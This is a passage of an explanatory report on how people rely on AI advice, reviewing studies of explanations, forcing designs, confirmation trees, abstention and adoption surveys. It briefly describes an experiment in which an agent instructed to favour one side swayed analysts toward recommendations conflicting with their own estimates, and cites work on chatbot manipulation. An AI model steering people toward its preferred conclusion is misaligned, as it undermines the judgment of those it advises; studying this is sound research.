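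When a question has no right answer, researchers can still check whether people contradict themselves. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested whether the agent's preference led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as rolling out a programme whose estimated benefit was below the board's threshold. The estimated effect was an increase of 23 percentage points in the share of analysts who did so, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

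Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose examining how wide a range of circumstances supports a model's recommendation, which they call its "epistemic warrant". They cannot observe this directly, so they estimate it by asking the model variations of a question and checking whether its preference changes.

For the cooperative, an analyst might ask a model whether to use yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. The first test repeats the question several times, and the second changes only the wording or the order of the options. If the recommendation changes in either test, it has no warrant. The third test adds realistic details, such as members having little land, or having plenty of land but little cash. A recommendation that changes in this test has conditional warrant. The fourth test moves to a broader or related setting, such as farming cooperatives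 in general. A recommendation that changes only in this test has basic warrant, and one that stays the same in all four has strong warrant.

A sensible model would probably use yield per hectare when land is scarce and yield per unit of cost when cash is scarce, so whether its recommendation is justified would depend on which is scarce. Knowing this would help the analyst, who could ask the board which resource matters more. Being told that the model is 90% confident would not have prompted that question.

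Vardi and Sedoc tested these categories on 100 choices across 22 topics. People judged the choices independently, and they agreed with each other more when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. Experts had sorted another 40 choices by warrant in advance. For all six models tested on these, the average rating rose or stayed the same from each of the experts' categories to the next stronger one.

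The tests measure how firmly a model holds a preference, even if the preference is bad. A model that chose yield per hectare regardless of what the analyst said about land and cash would get the highest rating, although those details should have mattered. The agent that picked the same five options in 91% of runs would probably do well on the first test, which measures only consistency. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that ratings also depend on the model and on which variations the tester considers reasonable. Their experiments evaluated the ratings but did not test whether analysts who saw a rating of conditional warrant would stop and ask the board.

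## Which ways of giving advice reduce errors

Vardi and Sedoc's ratings are one of many proposals for changing how AI systems present advice. When a question has a right answer, researchers can test a change by comparing how often people follow the advice with and without it. A good change should make people follow wrong advice less often, without an equal drop for right advice. In their review, Raees and Papangelis similarly define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

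A remedy can pass this test and still make decisions less accurate. In the earlier example, a person working alone was right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. Right advice contradicted her in 25.5% of cases and wrong advice in 10.5%. If a remedy reduces how often she follows such advice by 20 percentage points when it is wrong and 10 points when it is right, she avoids about 2.1 errors per 100 cases but makes about 2.6 new ones.

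### Explanations

Explanations can help people catch an AI system's mistakes, as designers expected, but only if people check the reasons given. If a system highlights the words that led it to call a review positive, a reader may notice that it missed the sarcasm and reject the label. But she may instead take the highlighting itself as a sign that the system is competent.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so nobody could do well simply by deferring to it. Online workers judged beer and book reviews or answered LSAT questions. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. The explanations did not improve accuracy. On beer reviews, workers averaged 89% without an explanation and 88% with an explanation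 of the recommended answer. Such explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is consistent with people accepting more of both its correct and incorrect advice.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both possible answers when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In each set of reviews, the AI was less confident about 25 and right on 18 of them, so making people sceptical of all 25 risked leading them to reject a lot of correct advice.

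Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations fail when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument about an LSAT question may be no easier than working through the question. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where they saved more effort, but not in easy ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when right answers paid more.

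These results mainly concern how people respond to wrong advice, and a full test would also cover right advice. But an explanation that makes an answer quick to check should help people confirm right advice as well as reject wrong advice. The source data that Israeli personnel saw, described in *Black Box Warfare*, might have worked this way.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was wrong half the time by design. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer.

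People who found the AI more transparent switched more often to both right and wrong answers, and the estimated effects were almost identical (0.174 and 0.173). They also tended to trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and people who did either tended to follow wrong advice more often. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often.

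Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can produce overreliance, but their evidence that explanations caused it is weak. The correlation between receiving explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. They assigned explanations at random, but participants rated the AI's transparency themselves after finishing the task, so some may have called it transparent because they had already decided to follow it.

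In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output (p = 0.002). This is compatible with the experiments, because augmentation is the gain over people working alone, which can rise even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In the earlier example, if an explanation raises the follow rate for all advice from 50% to 70%, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80.5%. The same change would not help people whose AI was right only half the time, as in the car experiment. The meta-analysis also compared different experiments, so something other than the explanations may account for the larger gains.

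Berger and colleagues looked more directly at whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. They combined ten datasets, four of which included explanations, in 16 conditions, and found no clear overall improvement. In one of those four, dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer did no better when the advice was explained.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, in which a doctor might have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

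Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with an AI that gave advice about meals. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

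The forcing designs reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. On these questions, they found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people with no AI found it 49% of the time.

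Across all questions, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions with right suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing seems to pass the test, because it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 points and with right ones by only about 5. But right suggestions were three times as common, so the correct answers lost on those questions offset most of those gained on the others.

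Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale, but did not like them significantly less overall. Only people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy demanding thinking, clearly disliked them, and these people also gained the most from forcing. Even mild dislike could matter at work, where staff may use a system for years and learn to click through the extra steps.

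Other experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, cites two of them. In one, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the other, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the full solution. That fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that making advice easier to check reduces overreliance.

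Requiring people to give their own answer first had only a small effect in the alien puzzles when there was no timer. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of rearrest predictions suggests that this requirement changes how much people rely on AI, rather than how well they choose when to rely on it. It may therefore be most useful where people follow advice too often, whether the advice is right or wrong. It could do harm by making people more independent where they already reject most correct advice, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined.

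### Asking a second person to settle disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to judge the AI's advice because they never see it. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides the case.

Suppose both people are right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, as in the earlier example, with independent errors. The first person and the AI are then both right in 59.5% of cases and disagree in 36%, and the second person picks the right answer in 70% of those disagreements. The accuracy of the tree is therefore:

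0.595 + 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.847

The table compares this with other arrangements. Berger and colleagues found that, on average, people followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, and the table uses these rates for the person who receives advice.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human work per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.0% | 100 judgments |
| Person who receives AI advice | 76.6% | 100 judgments, 36 of them reconsidered |
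| Hybrid confirmation tree | 84.7% | 136 judgments |
| AI alone | 85.0% | None |

The tree does much better than the person with advice but no better than the AI alone. If the second person were a senior colleague who is right 80% of the time, the tree would be right 88.3% of the time, more often than the AI. The senior colleague would still judge only 36 of the 100 cases.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by combining judgments that people in the ten datasets had already made without AI. In every dataset, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). People who were least accurate on their own gained the most. The tree also did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons with explained advice. It did worse in three, all on deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's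 judgment couldn't help much.

The tree does not pass the test for remedies in the usual way, because it improves accuracy mostly by giving more weight to an AI that was right 77% of the time, not by being much better at finding the AI's mistakes. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where the AI was right and 53% of cases where it was wrong. People who received advice sided with the AI far less often in both kinds of case. With a less accurate AI, the same procedure could lower accuracy.

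The worked example somewhat overstates the tree's accuracy, because people and AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the second person sided with the AI at these observed rates, accuracy would fall from 84.7% to 82.5%. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the first person and the AI agree, because nobody reviews the case again.

The amount of extra work depends on how often the first person and the AI disagree, because only those cases go to a second person. In the deception task, they disagreed on 22% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews. The people in these datasets never worked in a confirmation tree. In a real hospital, a second doctor would know that the first doctor and the AI had disagreed on every case she received, which might change how she judged it. A live trial could measure this effect and how long patients waited for her answer.

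### Withholding some of the advice

A system could also withhold advice when it is unlikely to help, which researchers call AI abstention. Suppose an AI that would make 15 errors in 100 cases withholds its advice on 20 of them, including 8 it would get wrong. The advice it still gives is right about 91% of the time instead of 85%, but the person gets no advice on 12 cases where the AI would have been right.

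How people react to the missing advice could add to this benefit or reduce it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and several clearly worse ones. Some participants learned that the AI would give advice only when it judged that advice would be useful, and it then gave none on two decisions. The others received advice every time. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it.

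Abstention increased acceptance among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, from 38.2% without it to 53.3% with it. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% without abstention and 68.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answers were wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later. With abstention, acceptance did not fall. Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding with abstention, but this explained only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. In an exploratory analysis, abstention had a more favorable effect on the accuracy of final answers for self-rated experts than for other participants.

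This experiment can't show whether abstention passes the test, because the AI never recommended a bad option. If it had made mistakes, self-rated experts might also have accepted more wrong advice. The researchers chose at random when the AI would give no advice, so they measured only how people respond to abstention. An AI that abstained when it was likely to be wrong could do more good, but one that assigned high confidence to wrong answers would still give bad advice.

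### Flagging a decision or recommending an action

A system can point out that a decision is important and leave the person to work out what to do, or it can recommend a particular choice. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* calls the first an attention signal and the second an action signal. For example, a hospital system might warn a doctor that a patient is getting worse, or it might recommend a diagnosis and treatment.

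Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in chess games. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

Action signals improved the immediate move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on later moves. Both were better than no help. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals, because knowing that a position is critical is of little use to a player who cannot find the right move.

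The researchers attribute the later mistakes to players putting in less effort, and one player admitted to having become lazy. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues suggest another possible reason in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The best move for a strong chess program may depend on follow-up moves that a person would not find. A player who accepts it could end up in a position she does not understand, even if she thinks as hard as before. A simpler recommendation might work better. The same could happen to a doctor who starts a treatment she does not know how to manage.

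The chess AI was highly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of wrong advice. An attention signal has the advantage of not giving the person a wrong answer to copy, but it can still miss important decisions or flag unimportant ones. If players come to expect a signal at every critical moment, they may pay less attention when none appears, like the students in the simulated cockpit who missed events that their aid had not flagged.

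### Training with failures

Training can show people a system's mistakes before they use it for real decisions. In the simulated nuclear crisis, seeing one failure seems to have helped people reject a false warning, though they might have rejected a correct one too.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach, which was to vary what people were told about an AI before using it. In their study, 418 people in Britain rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group was first told that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment. Of the introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance. Rating more cases did not steadily improve the match, perhaps because participants never learned which assessments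 were right. The study measured trust and related beliefs, so it does not show whether people would have followed wrong advice less often. A better test of training would include right and wrong advice on similar cases, with feedback on both.

### When there is little time

Several of these remedies work by making people spend longer on a decision, so they may fail in an emergency. A 30-second wait could use up all the time a doctor or an air-defence officer has. Explanations also take time to read, and people who saw them seemed to get worse at judging advice about hotel reviews when they had only 30 seconds.

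Requiring a first answer may still work under milder pressure. In the alien puzzles, it reduced agreement with poor recommendations by 15 percentage points with a 60-second timer and by 5 points without one. But participants could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out, which is often impossible in an emergency.

The confirmation tree adds a delay whenever the first person and the AI disagree. An organisation could avoid most of this delay by having two people judge every case at the same time, but that would take 200 judgments per 100 cases instead of the 136 in the worked example. This might make sense for a few very important decisions, such as whether to fire on an aircraft, but few hospitals could afford it for every scan.

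Training happens before the emergency, so it adds no delay. When the AI abstains, there is no extra step either, but the person has to work out an answer alone, possibly on a hard case with little time.

Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot must turn to avoid a collision. This is their advice rather than a result of the chess experiment. It depends on the signal being reliable, because acting quickly on a false signal can cause an error, as it did when the pilots shut down a working engine after a false fire warning.

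## Which people, tasks and systems have not been tested

The recommendation to use action signals in emergencies came from an experiment with chess players. To apply much of the research on AI advice, readers must similarly assume that the findings carry over from the people and tasks studied to others that matter more. The table compares eleven of the main studies. "Planted" means the researchers decided which advice would be wrong.

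| Task | Participants | Relevant expertise | AI advice | Time limit | Real consequences | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cockpit | 80 students | None | Scripted, planted errors | Events in real time | None | 100 events |
| Reasoning puzzles | 1,294 people | None | Chatbot, planted errors | 30 seconds for some | 20-cent bonus for some | 7 puzzles |
| Identifying aircraft | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Officer training (cadets only) | Scripted, planted errors | 7 or 10 seconds | None | 10 images, about 12 minutes |
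| Nuclear crisis | 113 people | 68% had none | Written by the researcher, planted error | 1 minute 45 seconds | None | 5 crises |
| Approving strikes | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Military | Replica of a real system | None known | None | A survey |
| Estimating tumour cells | 28 pathology professionals | Pathology | Working model, its own errors | 10 seconds for half the images | None | 20 images, twice |
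| Diagnosing invented patients | 44 physicians | Medicine | ChatGPT, planted errors for half the group | 75 minutes in all | None | 6 cases |
| Analysing farm data | 50 specialists | Statistics | Working agent, told to take sides | None known | None | About an hour |
| Treating patients in Kenya | 103 clinical officers | Primary care | Working model | Clinic workload | Patients' health | 9,691 patients |
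| Colonoscopy in Poland | 19 endoscopists | Colonoscopy | Working model | Clinic workload | Patients' health | 6 months |
| Checking scans for blood clots | 389 radiologists | Radiology | Working model | Hospital workload | Patients' health | 5 years |

No study in the table combines experts, a strict deadline, real consequences and advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. In every experiment with a time limit of a few seconds or minutes, a wrong answer harmed nobody. In the studies where patients could come to harm, experts used working systems for long periods, but the researchers did not control when the advice was wrong. The table also includes no studies of ministers, generals or chief executives.

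### What reviews of the research have counted

A survey by Lai and colleagues found that most studies in this area used tasks from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice but rarely recruited people who worked in those fields, according to *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered research up to 2021, before most people had used a language model.

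The more recent review by Raees and Papangelis suggests that little has changed. In 20 of its 22 studies, the participants were lay people or online workers. Seven studies only simulated the AI, and almost half used tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. The studies were not especially small, with an average of 309 participants.

Raees and Papangelis kept only studies that measured overreliance or underreliance directly. Most of those came from conferences on human-computer interaction, so their selection leaves out much of the medical research. Their figures show that researchers who measure reliance directly seldom test experts, but they don't show that nine-tenths of all research on AI advice uses lay people.

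Simulating the AI lets researchers choose exactly when it fails, but people may find invented errors easier or harder to spot than real ones. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a working model. They trained it on one set of tissue images, then also gave it images from other sets, and they attribute its errors to the differences between the sets. Real systems often fail in the same way when a hospital's patients or equipment differ from the training data.

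Participants may also have the wrong motives. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, all on studies of paid online workers, so their review can't show how common such participants are. Of these papers, 47 described a basic payment plus a bonus. The review reports that another 41 described only a basic payment, but its other totals imply 36. Someone who is paid the same for any answer has little reason to treat an imaginary cancer diagnosis as important. Kaur and colleagues warn that money, rather than the stakes of the decision, may become participants' main motive.

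Few studies give participants a chance to learn from their mistakes. Berger and colleagues report that only 6 of the 124 studies surveyed by Lai and colleagues gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. None of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined compared people who received this feedback with people who did not.

Berger and colleagues compared studies that gave people feedback on whether they were right with studies that did not. They measured synergy, which is negative when people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. Synergy averaged −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. Where the AI also explained its advice, the averages were −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Both positive estimates are uncertain enough that the true values could be zero, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. But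 if an experiment confirmed the pattern, the finding of negative synergy might apply mainly to people who never learn whether they were right.

### What senior decision-makers think and what they do

Most of the evidence about senior people concerns their attitudes to AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI systems whose features, such as precision and the number of civilian deaths, varied at random. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

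Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower for systems with the most civilian deaths than for systems with at most two. Officers had more trust in systems that were very precise or under international regulation, and less in systems that worked without any human control.

The officers in Lushenko's survey received no advice, so it cannot show whether they would defer to machines. Lushenko says its results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically, but an officer who reports moderate trust in a system might follow all of its recommendations during a crisis, or none. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that it measured trust only once. It also described a new battlefield technology on land, in the air or in space, although the paper is about decisions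 at the highest level of war. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level to another, but this has not been tested.

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, asked a much blunter question of 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, including 503 executives. Of the executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who manage nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*).

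As Peck points out, the Charter report's survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice when they make important decisions. Someone who trusts AI more than their own judgment about spreadsheets may never ask it whether to close a factory. The report also says executives were handing over mental effort to AI "more than anyone", but its figures don't support this, because 34.8% of managers below executive level also said they trusted AI more than themselves.

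*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, came closer to observing behaviour. It describes two crisis exercises from early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players chose how a nuclear-armed state should respond as a rival attacked its ally. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of players how far the rival had built AI into its military and left the others uncertain. In the opening round, the two groups chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military responses.

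The players had no AI advice of their own, so the exercise did not test reliance on it. The exercise was also too small to rule out that what they knew about the rival affected their choices. With about 15 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 50 percentage points or more in the share choosing an option. CSIS may be right that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but a leader can keep the final decision and still accept every recommendation.

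A workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026) included AI-assisted information in a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis. The participants came from the organisation's network of younger leaders, and some were military advisers. They were probably more like real decision-makers than students are, but they would not make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis.

### What real leaders would add

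Leaders usually decide from briefings. In the nuclear crisis simulation that Tao describes in *AI-nuclear integration*, participants could read all 25 warning indicators and compare them with the AI's assessment. A head of government would probably see a summary written by someone else, perhaps with the AI's help, and would have less chance to notice a contradiction. But leaders have spent years receiving confident advice from people, some of it wrong, and may have learned to question it. An experiment with leaders could show which of these differences matters more.

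Such an experiment could be small. In Tao's simulation, 31% of people launched a strike after seeing the AI succeed every time, compared with 9% after seeing it fail once. A researcher would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Lushenko has already surveyed senior officers at two war colleges. Asking similar officers to make decisions with right and wrong AI advice would reveal much more about their reliance on it than asking how much they trust it.

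Students and members of the public are reasonable substitutes for professionals when they can learn the task quickly and the study concerns a mistake that most people make. Undergraduates and pilots both acted on automated warnings when they had good reason to check other instruments first, so the student experiments were a useful guide to a problem in real cockpits. Substitutes are less useful for estimating how often professionals make the mistake. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public, and Dutch civil servants did not show the preference for stereotyped advice that researchers found in the public.

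Researchers could give the same test to a small group of leaders and a large group of substitutes. If both groups respond similarly to a change, such as seeing the AI fail, researchers could use the substitutes for the many follow-up experiments, since there are too few leaders for them. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid- and late-career officers, whose age and experience could make them more or less prone to bias than cadets.

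### Groups and chains of command

Nearly all of these experiments test one person who receives the advice and makes the decision alone. In an organisation, several people may handle the advice before the decision-maker sees it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Each does a competent job, but an important assumption or doubt can be lost along the way, which Hill calls qualification attrition.

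Hill presents a theory without data, but it deserves a test. If people pass on a warning about the AI's uncertainty 80% of the time at each of the three handovers, the warning reaches the executive only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Warnings that reduce overreliance in an experiment on individuals might therefore do much less in a company, because the person who decides would often never read them.

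Groups could be better than individuals at catching wrong AI recommendations. If three people independently check a wrong recommendation and each has a 50% chance of noticing the error, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. But if each assumes the others have checked, all three may look less carefully than one person working alone. The person who notices the error must also be willing to speak up and able to persuade a superior.

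Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that soldiers and commanders may shift responsibility for a decision to the AI, and that deference to authority makes this worse. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams. These could also test the effect of procedures that tell staff to trust a system too much.

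### Errors that come from a missing alert

Most experiments record only how people respond to a recommendation, so they cannot detect omission errors, where a person does nothing because no alert came. In the West Point experiment, participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, and they moved on to the next aircraft when none came. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure omission errors.

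A person can score perfectly in such an experiment and still be unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a blood clot, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 40 healthy scans. A radiologist examines only the flagged scans, accepting all 45 correct flags and rejecting all 40 wrong ones. Her reliance on the AI is ideal by the usual measures, but she misses the five clots it didn't flag.

Studies that include only the cases an AI flags could be wrong about which remedy works best. Suppose a hospital trains radiologists to examine more closely each scan that an AI flags for a possible clot. They may reject more false alarms, but if the extra work leaves them less time for unflagged scans, they may also miss more clots. A study of flagged scans alone would count the training as a success because it would leave out the clots missed on unflagged scans.

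War on the Rocks (2026), an online publication on defence, argues that an AI-generated list of military targets can narrow a decision so much that the reviewer never sees other targets or the option not to strike. An officer could reject every bad target on the list without asking what the system had left out. To detect this, researchers would need a comparison group that works without the list. In the simulated cockpit, students without an aid noticed almost all of the events that the aid failed to announce.

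### Agents used for weeks

The statisticians who analysed the farm data worked with an agent for about an hour, but many organisations already use agents routinely. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 business decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents play some part in their organisation's decisions, while 66% said they trust such systems. The survey asked about opinions and did not measure reliance.

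Researchers have studied long-term use of simpler systems. Ogawa and colleagues interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company that had used AI for more than four years to predict how well an advertisement would perform. The designers valued its efficiency but found its scores sometimes conflicted with their own judgment. Because the company had built the system into their work, they might have to act on a score they did not trust. Interviews can't show how often the designers followed a wrong score. The system also only scored designs that people were working on, and did not carry out a project as an agent does.

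An analyst might be less easily swayed by an agent after weeks of working with it than in the first hour. The statisticians were new to farming data, and many had no opinion before they saw the agent's. Someone who works with the same data every day would form opinions, and might learn which of the agent's tendencies to distrust.

The agent's influence could also grow over time. Suppose an analyst accepts a doubtful measure of productivity from the agent in the first week and builds ten analyses on it. Changing her mind in the sixth week would mean redoing them all, so she has a reason to defend the choice even if she now doubts it. She may also check less as the agent completes more tasks without an obvious mistake.

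To test whether long use of an AI agent makes analysts less careful, researchers could give them the same kind of agent for two months and randomly decide whether it first makes a particular error in the first week or the seventh. If more analysts accept the error in the seventh week, that would suggest it does. Researchers would also need a group that did the same work without the agent, to separate the effect of using it from the effect of growing familiar with the data.

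### Rare failures of a system that is nearly always right

The hardest gap to close concerns systems that almost never fail. Suppose a system gives one wrong recommendation in 1,000. The chance that a participant sees at least one wrong recommendation in an experiment with 20 questions is

1 − 0.999^20 = 0.02

or 2%. With 309 participants, the average in the review by Raees and Papangelis, the experiment would produce 6,180 recommendations, of which only about six would be wrong. That is far too few to measure how often people follow wrong advice. Collecting 100 wrong recommendations would take about 5,000 participants.

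When an AI system is rarely wrong, researchers plant errors in its advice so that participants will encounter some, which makes the system less accurate than the real one. If the real system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, one error in 20 questions is 50 times the real rate. In many of these experiments half of the advice is wrong, which is 500 times the real rate. Participants who notice several errors have good reason to become suspicious, while users of the real system might work for months without seeing one.

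A short experiment also can't show participants how reliable a system is. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. Someone who has seen 20 right answers therefore can't tell whether the system fails once in 20 cases or once in 1,000, and the second system would need much less checking.

The AI's error rate can reverse a conclusion about a remedy even if people respond to the remedy in the same way. In the earlier example, a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and her errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose training makes her 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice that contradicts her, and only 1 point less likely to follow right advice. That would be an excellent result in an experiment. The table shows how the training would affect her accuracy with three systems.

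| How often the AI is wrong | Errors avoided per 10,000 cases | New errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 15 |
| 5% | 70 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 30 |

When the AI is wrong half the time, the training prevents far more errors than it causes. When the AI fails once in 1,000 cases, the training causes about 21 times as many errors as it prevents, because nearly all the advice the user now rejects is right. The training could still be worthwhile if the rare failure were a false warning of a nuclear attack and the new errors were minor. But an organisation could not use an experiment with frequent AI errors to estimate how many new errors to expect when failures are rare.

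The table also assumes that the training changes her behaviour by the same amount whatever the system's accuracy. The training might have less effect on someone who has seen the system give thousands of right answers.

Researchers could keep the error rate realistic by planting a single error among 1,000 cases. At 30 seconds per case, each participant would work for more than eight hours and receive wrong advice only once. Researchers could also use hospital records. If the AI in the blood-clot study had been wrong once in 1,000 scans, its 117,063 scans would have contained about 117 errors, enough for a useful estimate of how people respond to wrong advice. But someone would first have to find those errors without relying on either the AI or the radiologists who had worked with it.

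## Why the evidence lags behind adoption

Many researchers study AI advice, so a lack of studies does not explain these gaps. The meta-analysis of generative AI alone covered 420 papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that such research is growing. Their count also omits many studies, because they accepted only peer-reviewed experiments in English that compared people working with a generative AI system to people working alone. They excluded studies of simple classifiers and experiments in which researchers only pretended to have an AI. The simulated cockpit and the West Point aircraft task would not have qualified.

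Anyone who calls the research thin must therefore mean that it doesn't match the decisions people now make with AI. To test that claim, we need to know who uses AI and for what.

### What adoption surveys measure

Published adoption figures range from 7% to 81%, mainly because the surveys cover different groups and define use differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the OECD's figures (2026), and a European Central Bank study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) cover businesses. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* and Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) cover American employees. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* covers physicians.

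| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |
| OECD | Firms in OECD countries with data, 2025 | Any use the firm reports | 20.2% |
| Cyprus Mail | About 6,000 euro area firms, 2025 | Any use | About 70% |
| | | Use the firm calls significant | 7% |
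| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| | | Daily | 16% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64, May 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| AMA | US physicians, early 2026 | AI in their practice | 81% |

The Census figure is low partly because a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and found that 18% of businesses used AI. Weighting businesses by number of employees raised the share to 32%, according to the paper's abstract. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so the estimates could be wrong if AI users were more or less willing to answer.

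Growth is also hard to measure with this survey. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A comparison across that date would count businesses that already used AI for, say, marketing as new users. The share of businesses using AI has grown moderately since then. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put it at about a quarter in December 2026.

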